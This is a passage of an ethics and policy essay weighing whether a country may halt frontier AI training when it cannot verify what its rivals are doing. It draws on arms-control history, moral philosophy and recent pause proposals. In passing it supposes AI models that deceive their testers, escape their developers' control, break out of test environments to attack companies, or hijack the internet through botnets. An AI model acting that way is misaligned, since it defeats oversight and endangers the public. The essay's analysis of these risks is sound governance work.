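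Supporters of the standard can answer that they never meant it to cover product recalls. They mean a halt on the whole frontier, which could lose the country its lead, whereas withdrawing one model for a few weeks would not. This answer is convincing, but it changes the standard. If a halt is acceptable when the country loses little ground, then the decision depends on how much ground it would lose, and verification matters only when it affects that estimate. The exemption also can't be limited to deployment. Stopping a single training run because the model had begun to deceive its testers might set the country back no more than a recall would.

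One could also reply that a recall achieves nothing while rivals sell equally capable models, and Anthropic made a similar point about the June directive. This objection is fair when the danger is misuse, because a hacker can switch to another model. It is much weaker when the danger is that the model itself will escape its developer's control, because withdrawing the model removes that danger whatever rivals are selling.

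Amir makes a similar argument in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He supports some restraints that benefit a country regardless of what its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force, because an army whose weapons escalate without permission endangers itself first. He distinguishes these from a freeze, in which each country gives up an advantage on the assumption that its rival is doing the same. But a laboratory with a model it can't control also endangers its own country first, so stopping that model belongs with the restraints he supports, even if a freeze on all frontier training does not.

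### Who has to prove what

The last objection is that the standard requires proof only from people who want to halt. Continuing also relies on beliefs that nobody has verified: that the rival would use the halt to catch up, that it would do something terrible with its lead, that it would not stop if the leader stopped, and that the country's own developers can control the models they are building. A government that demanded proof of all these before allowing training to continue would have to halt immediately.

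Irreversible harm is a reason for caution about both halting and continuing, so it cannot justify putting the whole burden on halting. Supporters of the unequal burden might say that a lost lead could be impossible to recover, while a country that continues can always halt later. A long halt may indeed lose the lead for good. But after a short halt the leading country can resume, and a catastrophe caused by continuing could be just as permanent as a defeat.

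A country could more reasonably ask how likely secret progress abroad is and how much harm it would do. In the earlier break-even example, which left out forgone benefits, a halt was worthwhile if it raised the chance of losing the lead by less than 18 percentage points. Suppose a halt would raise that chance by 40 points if China secretly continued, and not at all if China had really stopped. It would then be worthwhile if the probability of secret Chinese progress was below 45% (18 / 40). If losing the lead were as bad as a catastrophe, the 18-point limit would fall to 5.4 points and the probability would have to be below about 14%, whereas a demand for certainty in effect requires it to be zero.

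Arms control offers a precedent for acting without full proof. According to an American statement in the CIA's *SALT II*, the government did not need evidence beyond reasonable doubt to suspect a violation. Under the same standard, a government that had halted AI training could restart it on good evidence that a rival was advancing. This makes a halt safer, since weaker evidence usually arrives sooner. It also leads to more false alarms, and a halt would not last if the government restarted training after every rumour.

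Verification doesn't remove the need to judge a rival's intentions, either. The Congressional Research Service notes that analysts can start by assuming the other side wants to cheat or that it intends to comply, and that their choice may reflect the politics of the time. The American government's confidence in START rested partly on such a judgement about Russia. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reported that the United States and Russia might keep observing New START's limits after the treaty expired, though it was unclear whether any verification would continue.

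### What each version permits

The strict standard forbids every halt in principle, with or without a treaty, because no search can deliver the certainty it requires.

The effective standard permits a limited halt now, including a unilateral halt on training and research, if the rival needs about 12 months to catch up and the government can detect an advance and restart within eight months. The margin is only four months, and it disappears if the rival can catch up in eight months or less. With the same response time, the standard does not allow a joint pause to last much beyond 14 months unless detection or restarting becomes faster.

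Under the deterrent standard, an agreed pause could be justified in principle but not under present conditions. This standard leaves room for more undetected cheating than the effective standard does, but it depends on the rival having something to lose. The United States and China have not agreed on a limit that either could be caught breaking, and there is no monitoring system to catch them. A unilateral halt also fails the deterrent standard for now, because China could gain ground by continuing and has given no clear sign that it prefers a joint halt to a race.

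## Does it matter morally that a rival would build it anyway?

Suppose a government knows that its rival will keep training frontier models, so it would learn nothing new from verification. It might argue that the dangerous model will exist whether or not its own companies build it, so halting would prevent no harm, and that nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that prevents no harm. If this is right, the government is morally permitted to halt training but not required to.

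People often confuse the claim that a rival would build the model anyway with the stronger claim that a halt would make things worse, because the rival would build it less carefully or put it to worse use. If the stronger claim is true, the government may have a duty not to halt.

Both arguments are familiar from the arms trade. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, reports that Prince Charles allegedly defended an appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying "if the UK doesn't sell [arms] someone else will". In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and says it often fails because the sales often do leave the regime's victims worse off. Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines the stronger claim, which he calls the mitigation argument. Jeremy Hunt, a former British foreign secretary, argued that if Britain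 stopped arming Saudi Arabia it would lose its influence over the war in Yemen. Christensen finds it implausible that Britain has used this influence to do enough good to outweigh the harm. By the same test, a country that says it must stay ahead of a careless rival should be able to show how its lead has made AI safer.

Christensen also asks what would happen if Britain stopped selling arms. Another supplier might step in, the Saudis might fight on without one, or they might have to fight less. Similarly, if the US halted training and research, a rival might build the same model just as soon, or it might take longer because it had less American work to copy. A delay of several months would matter if somebody used the time to make the model safer.

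Saying that somebody else will do it is also a weaker justification for a country training a frontier model than for an arms dealer. A dealer's sale may replace another dealer's, but training a model does not usually stop a rival from training one too. In the earlier break-even example, a halt lowered the total risk even though the rival continued. A halt would have made no difference only in special cases, such as when the rival was certain to cause a catastrophe.

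### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example of this problem comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but his colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

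Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, that less careful developers would set the pace, was similar.

Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effects on everyone's welfare, would find it obvious that George should take the job. On that view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If George has built his life around opposing such weapons, it is absurd to expect him to give that up because of another man's enthusiasm, and demanding it attacks his integrity. Williams concludes that taking the job would be wrong.

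Williams does not think people should always refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In his other example, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills the other one himself. Williams suspects the utilitarian is right that Jim should accept, although he doesn't find it obvious. He suggests it may matter that the captives are standing in front of Jim, while the victims of George's weapons are hypothetical. The victims of a future AI catastrophe are hypothetical too, but they could far outnumber the victims in either example.

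Williams's argument applies most easily to individuals. An engineer who refuses to work on a frontier model because she thinks it is too dangerous is in much the same position as George. A minister deciding whether to halt training is acting for millions of people, and they will suffer the consequences if he keeps his conscience clean but makes the wrong decision. He can resign to avoid taking part, but that doesn't settle what his government should do.

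### When "it makes no difference" is true

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) also discusses a weapons scientist, but defends the view that only consequences matter. Glover nevertheless thinks people claim far too often that what they do makes no difference.

In one of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they come back with moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet all the lunches are gone. He concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could notice that share by itself.

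A catastrophe either happens or does not, much like the result in Glover's example of an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already certain to win changes nothing. But nobody knows in advance which AI programme, if any, will cause a catastrophe, so each one can add to the probability.

Glover also tells the scientist to consider side effects. If he refuses the job on principle, he may find more useful research and may make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes it, the disappointed candidates would probably just complain about the lack of vacancies. Glover admits that an obscure scientist will have little influence, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The United States is more like Russell, because every other government with an AI programme would notice if it halted training. Some might follow its example, though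 others might see a chance to get ahead.

Effects of this kind can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals. Each country that joins an AI race gives the others another reason to race, so a government that says its decision changes nothing may be ignoring that decision's effect on its rivals.

Sometimes, though, the side effects are too small to matter, and then Glover accepts the argument and would let the scientist take the job. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that a lie may come to dominate the world but not through me, because others may suffer when one person refuses to take part in a wrong. He also rejects the question "what if everyone did that?" as a guide for states. A nuclear power that asked it might disarm, and then be destroyed because the others had not.

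Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, criticizes Glover's assumption that failing to do one's share is unfair only if it makes things harder for others, since many people think unfairness is bad in itself. Derek Parfit's example of two gunmen is also difficult for Glover. They shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he made no difference, but somebody has done wrong. Parfit's answer is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The United States and China could be in the gunmen's position if each built a model that would have caused a catastrophe even without the other's.

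Supporters of Williams cannot ignore consequences either. Writing about career choice, MacAskill (2014) argues that making a difference should be one important consideration in every moral theory.

Glover adds that people who accept the no-difference argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. A government that publicly justifies training a dangerous model by saying that China would train one anyway gives China the same excuse.

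### Should a country give up nuclear weapons alone?

Philosophers debated a similar question about states during the Cold War. Lackey recalls in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* that interest in nuclear policy revived in the early 1980s, and one question was whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

Douglas Lackey thought the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. He compared the expected harm of keeping the weapons with that of giving them up. Disarmament would make a nuclear war between the two sides impossible, but the Soviet Union might attack or dominate a disarmed America. Lackey concluded that utilitarians could support deterrence only if a one-sided attack after disarmament was more than 15 times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. If the chance of a one-sided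 attack was 15%, for example, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1%. He did not believe the difference was that large.

Critics of disarmament answered that the chance of war under deterrence was very low, while the chance of Soviet domination without it was much higher. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* describes this as a choice between a small chance of the worse disaster and a larger chance of the milder one. A country deciding whether to halt AI training faces a similar choice if it thinks a catastrophe would be worse than losing its lead.

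Gregory Kavka, one of Lackey's main critics, doubted that anyone could estimate the probabilities well enough for such a calculation. He proposed that people who must choose between two possible disasters of roughly similar size, and who can tell only which is more likely, should choose the option least likely to lead to any disaster. He thought this favoured deterrence. McMahan (1986) defended a principle that favoured disarmament. It holds that it is better to reduce the probability of a very bad outcome even if this makes a much less bad one more likely, provided the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction and there are no other serious drawbacks.

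In the earlier example, a halt lowered the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of losing the lead by four points, Kavka's and McMahan's rules would both favour the halt. If it raised that chance by 12 points, Kavka's rule would favour continuing, and McMahan's would no longer support the halt. Lackey's method would still favour halting if losing the lead was only 30% as bad as a catastrophe, because the limit on that increase would then be 18 points. So people who agree on the risks can still disagree about the halt.

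Sterba, discussing Lackey's argument, notes that a superpower's leaders might justify threatening nuclear retaliation by saying they did not believe the other side's strategy was really defensive. Either superpower could have said this about the other, just as the United States and China can each refuse to halt frontier AI because it does not trust the other to stop.

### Intending to do what would be wrong

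Kavka is better known for a paradox about threats. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (1978), he considers a country that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill huge numbers of innocent people for no purpose. So it might be right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do it. His argument depends on consequences mattering especially when the stakes are extremely high, an idea he develops in *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence*.

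Anthony Kenny and David Gauthier each rejected one half of Kavka's paradox. Kenny thought it was wrong to form the intention, and Gauthier thought it could be right to carry it out. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains* (1984).

A country that halts AI training could face the same paradox. To discourage its rival from continuing, it may have to intend to restart training if the rival doesn't stop. But if a race would probably end in catastrophe, restarting could be wrong. On Kavka's view, the government may still be right to intend this, provided that the intention makes a race less likely. Kenny's view would make a halt that depends on this threat harder to justify, but a halt with a fixed end date would not need the threat.

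In their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, the US Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only on certain conditions. Its sole purpose had to be to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. The United States should seek enough weapons for that purpose but not superiority, and should treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament. So the bishops thought the Soviet arsenal could excuse an American one for the time being, but only if the United States was trying to make both unnecessary.

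John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez went further and argued for unilateral nuclear disarmament. According to New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, they based their case on just-war principles, not pacifism. They objected that deterrence involves threats to destroy cities and whole societies, and they held that intending such destruction is wrong whatever the Soviet Union does.

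### What a government owes to its citizens and to everyone else

A government has a special duty to protect its citizens from foreign powers, because nobody else is likely to defend them. It also has a duty to protect them from dangerous companies at home. These duties conflict if halting AI training would make an accident at home less likely but strengthen a foreign power.

One way to resolve the conflict is to choose whichever policy leaves citizens safest overall, since deaths caused by a Chinese model are as bad as deaths caused by an American one. But many people would hold the American government more responsible for a disaster in an American laboratory, because it could have stopped the work. Similarly, a government would not normally let a factory poison a river just because a foreign factory upstream was poisoning it too. This responsibility gives the duty to prevent accidents at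 home some extra weight, but it does not cancel the duty of defence, because a government that let its country be conquered could not excuse itself by blaming the invaders.

Almost four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, but they have no vote on whether either country continues developing frontier AI. A government may put its own citizens first when it decides whom to rescue, just as a mother may save her own child from a flood before a neighbour's. It is much harder to justify endangering other people for its citizens' benefit, just as the mother may not protect her house by diverting the water into her neighbour's.

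An American government could reply that other countries would also suffer if China dominated the world. Some would agree, but others might fear American dominance more. In Williams's example the captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, which makes it easier to justify killing one of them. But the rest of the world has not asked the United States or China to take this risk on its behalf. The Chinese government has the same duties as the American one, both to its own citizens and to outsiders, so neither country can claim that only its fears count.

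### Which moral views can support a halt?

Someone who judges policies only by their consequences cannot support a training halt that has no effect on risk and no useful side effects, since it would give up the benefits of better models for nothing. They can support a halt whose effect is uncertain if it reduces expected harm by enough to outweigh the lost benefits. But they must also accept that if a sufficiently dangerous rival would otherwise build the dangerous model first, their own country should build it first instead.

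If harm that a government causes or permits counts for more than other harm, there can be a case for a halt even when the total risk stays the same. Suppose a halt makes an accident at home less likely and one abroad more likely by the same amount. The government would then be less responsible for any catastrophe, but its citizens would be no safer. Supporters of this view have to explain why citizens should make sacrifices to reduce their government's responsibility. Williams's appeal to integrity faces the same difficulty when a government makes the decision, and his example of Jim suggests that integrity can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake.

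An absolute prohibition would support a halt whatever the rival did, but what it should prohibit is hard to say. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez object to intending to kill innocent people, but AI developers do not intend to cause a catastrophe. Opponents of AI training would instead need a rule against imposing grave risks on others. They would have to decide how much risk is too much, since airlines and power stations also put people in some danger without their consent. Supporters of the rule would also have to accept that obeying it might lead to defeat.

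A government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to halt only if halting makes them safer. It also cannot consistently complain when foreign governments put its citizens at risk to benefit their own.

The bishops' position allows a country to continue some dangerous work for a while because its rival is continuing. If its conditions applied to AI, the country would have to make a serious effort to reach an agreement and could not pursue superiority for its own sake. An American government that wanted the largest possible lead, as Qian suspects many people in Washington do, would fail those conditions and could no longer justify continuing by pointing to China.

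## What kind of halt can be justified without verification?

A government that cannot see what its rivals are doing can most easily justify a halt that stops one dangerous project, ends on a known date and lets safety research continue. To justify a broader, longer halt, it needs better information about its rivals or stronger evidence of danger at home.

### How much to stop

A leading country that holds back a finished model loses little of its lead, because its rivals have one less model to copy. ChinaTalk supposes that following closely behind the United States gains China about six months of progress. If American companies then kept each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying release would not reduce the dangers inside the laboratory.

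Stopping one training run prevents a dangerous model from becoming more capable. Other developers in the country carry on, so the country's lead shrinks only if the stopped company was well ahead of them. The government also has less to prove, because it needs evidence about only one run, not the whole field.

A country that halts all frontier training and research risks losing its whole lead. A milder option is to limit inputs such as computing power, which ChinaTalk expects would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of that power reduces progress by a smaller share.

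A government could also restrict only the riskiest research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, and they oppose any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious countries. A unilateral halt on all frontier AI would probably have that effect.

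### What ends it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how limits on AI should end. It assumes a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used in a training run. Finke grades several conditions for raising the cap and discusses how people might manipulate them.

| Condition for easing the limits | How well it tracks the danger | How easily members can verify it | How someone could abuse it |
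|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to speed up on that date and lobby against renewal |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limits causes an incident |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Companies aim to pass the test without reducing the danger |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership the treaty requires refuses to join |
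| Extraordinary events that a member says threaten it | Low | Low | A government uses a doubtful event as an excuse to leave |

Finke recommends limits that last five years, while a new organisation writes the conditions for easing them. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

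A country acting alone could not copy this scheme. In Gan's scenario a halted leader stays ahead for only 12 months, so five years is far too long. The four-month notice period would also be a mistake, because a government that halts alone owes nobody notice. Finke chose four months because nobody has built a frontier data centre faster than that, so treaty members would have time to respond to an outsider who was catching up. If a government acting alone took six months to detect a rival's advance and then waited another four before restarting, it would have used up ten of its 12 months.

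The AI Futures Project would make developers show that their systems are safe. Under its proposal for the United States, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's models, and the government would cap that risk. Gan reports that in the group's worked example, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

A halt that ended only when a developer met such a standard would last as long as the danger did. However, it would ignore rivals, and a similar cap on risk made the world less safe in Gan's simulations when the follower was racing. The government could add a date by which it had to reconsider the halt. If the model was still dangerous then, the government would have to choose between accepting the danger and risking its lead.

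### Amodei's plan to slow down

A halt is also easier to justify if researchers can make good use of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical capabilities.

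Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access to their work, much like an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their safety promises.
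2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and only the last step of Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation. But Amodei is not proposing a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

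The difference between slowing and stopping matters for the year or two he hopes to gain. In Gan's simple example, a country with a six-month lead could not stop for two years, because its rival would catch up after one year. It could gain the two years by working at half speed instead. A model that was two years away would then take four years to arrive, and the country would still be ahead, though any complete halt later would have to be shorter.

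Critics doubt that the companies will be strict with themselves. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise to admit evaluators but reports that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. If a halt exempted safety research, someone with such access would have to check that developers were not presenting work on stronger models as safety work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

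### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China would stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most of the world would then join a consortium that would cap AI at the level of top human experts. From 2035 the consortium would keep that cap while alignment research matured, and from 2040 it would relax the limits if researchers had confirmed it was safe.

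Gan adds that inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and that developers could train models only in audited clusters. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports Plan A but opposes campaigns for companies and countries to stop alone with no plan for what happens if the race continues. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi summarises Alexander's worry that such campaigns would leave the world in a worse position if no agreement followed. thezvi disagrees, and thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Alexander's objection is much weaker against a halt with an end date and preparations to restart, because the government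 has already decided what to do if its rivals continue.

### Making the lead last longer

Better security would help a country stay ahead during a halt, and a country could also halt in order to improve its security. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make the companies fix their security before they train more powerful models.

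Unusually for a training halt, a company could end this one by improving its own security, whatever China was doing, and the improvement would also make the American lead harder to steal. But the halt might last a long time, because a determined state is very hard to keep out.

Limiting distillation could help too. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%. But it expects attackers to find ways round them, and rivals can still learn from the actions a model takes when it writes software, because customers can see them. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for datasets to become cheaper and by adopting methods that American companies have already tested. A government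 could not prevent all of this without restricting much ordinary trade and publishing.

mtslive's *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. If the share turned out to be large, an American slowdown might work nearly as well as a global one and could start much sooner. The author admits that this is speculation.

Chip controls could have a larger effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic cited an analysis predicting Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic benefits when its competitors are short of chips, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution. Amodei supports limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to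 pace AI development*.

These controls also make a slowdown look like an attack on China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would help the United States negotiate a treaty, and Fist and colleagues hope a longer lead would give it more leverage. They may be right once talks on limits begin, but China first has to believe that such talks are worth having. Better security at American laboratories is much less provocative, since China can hardly object to measures against theft. A government that wanted an agreement would do well to start with security and avoid announcing new chip controls on the day of the halt.

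The country also has to stay ready to restart. Developers would need to keep a saved copy of the unfinished model, enough chips to continue training it and the people who know how. If investors would not pay for this, the government might have to.

### What the companies' own pauses show

Companies have already tried small halts while their competitors continued. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model until January.

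It is too early to know what Anthropic will lose by its delay. Chinese developers did not obviously gain from OpenAI's delay. China's Kimi K3 slipped down the rankings that summer, but other American companies were still releasing models, so this is little evidence of what would be lost by pausing. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and the competitors who benefited may have been American.

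These pauses show that a developer can postpone a large training run and keep other research going. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a whole country stopped, because Chinese developers could still learn from the American companies that carried on, and each company that paused chose a time and length it could manage. A government responding to an emergency might have to stop work at a much worse time.

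### Who should judge what rivals are doing

A law could require intelligence agencies to report on foreign rivals before the government orders a halt. Requiring them to certify that rivals had stopped would mean adopting the verifiability standard, but the law could instead require only an estimate of how far behind the rivals were, which the agencies have some chance of providing.

Either requirement could block a halt. An agency that opposed a halt could delay its report or exaggerate the threat, and a developer would find secret evidence hard to challenge. Agencies also make honest mistakes, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. A government could also keep a halt in place by suppressing evidence that a rival was catching up.

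It would be safer to let an emergency order take effect without an intelligence finding, then require one before any renewal. By then the halt would have begun to reduce the country's lead, and the agencies would have had time to investigate. They could send their estimate, including any dissent, to both the congressional intelligence committees and the official seeking the renewal.

A fixed expiry date prevents a halt from continuing just because nobody acts to end it. But a developer could wait for the date without fixing anything, and a government could keep renewing the order out of habit. The law could address both problems by requiring new evidence of danger for each renewal, as the FRONTIER Act does.

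Judges are well placed to decide whether an incident happened and whether a halt order covers more than the danger requires. They know less about Chinese AI and would probably defer to the government on it. If the order had to wait for a court's approval, a developer could finish its training run during the proceedings. But a long review after the order took effect might come too late to help a developer that had been right to object. A good compromise would be to let the order take effect at once but require a hearing within a few weeks.

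### Ninety days or an open-ended ban

Suppose a model in training breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company. The government could stop that one run for 90 days or ban all frontier training and research until further notice. We can compare these options using Gan's simple example, which has a gap of 29 points and a catch-up time of 12 months.

The government doesn't need to know what China is doing before it issues the 90-day order. Even if the order stopped the whole American frontier, China would close only about 12 points of the 29-point gap. American developers would regain half of the lost ground within about five months of returning to full speed. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the other American developers would keep working. Even if China needed only four months to catch up, the order would end before it did, provided that the developer could resume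 immediately.

Under the open-ended ban, China would catch up after 12 months unless the United States noticed and restarted. With the eight-month response time from the earlier example, the United States would restart with four months to spare. But that assumes officials could lift the ban themselves. If Congress had to repeal it and took another six months, the United States would restart two months too late.

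The shorter order also does better under the break-even rule. Suppose repairs made during the 90 days would cut the run's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and China's programme has a 10% chance of causing one. The total risk of catastrophe would fall by 0.9 percentage points. If losing the lead is 30% as bad as a catastrophe, the order is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than three points. If losing the lead is just as bad, the limit is 0.9 points, and a short stop on one run might still stay below it.

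A ban that lasted longer than rivals needed to catch up would make losing the lead almost certain. If that loss were 30% as bad as a catastrophe, the ban would have to reduce domestic risk by about 33 percentage points to be worthwhile, or by 30 if the loss matters only to people who escape a catastrophe. If losing the lead were as bad as a catastrophe, no possible reduction would be enough. These figures leave out forgone benefits, which would be much larger for the ban than for a shorter halt.

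The ban also needs more evidence, because we can learn a lot from one incident about the run that caused it, but much less about every other model in the country. A government could point to similar escapes at other companies, but it would still have to explain why stopping the runs involved was not enough.

If the developer could not explain the incident after 90 days, the government could renew the order. Renewing it for one run might do the country little harm. But if the order had grown to cover the whole frontier, nine months of the 12-month catch-up time would remain at the first renewal, six at the second and three at the third. The third renewal would use up those last three months, so by then the government would need good evidence that China was not advancing.
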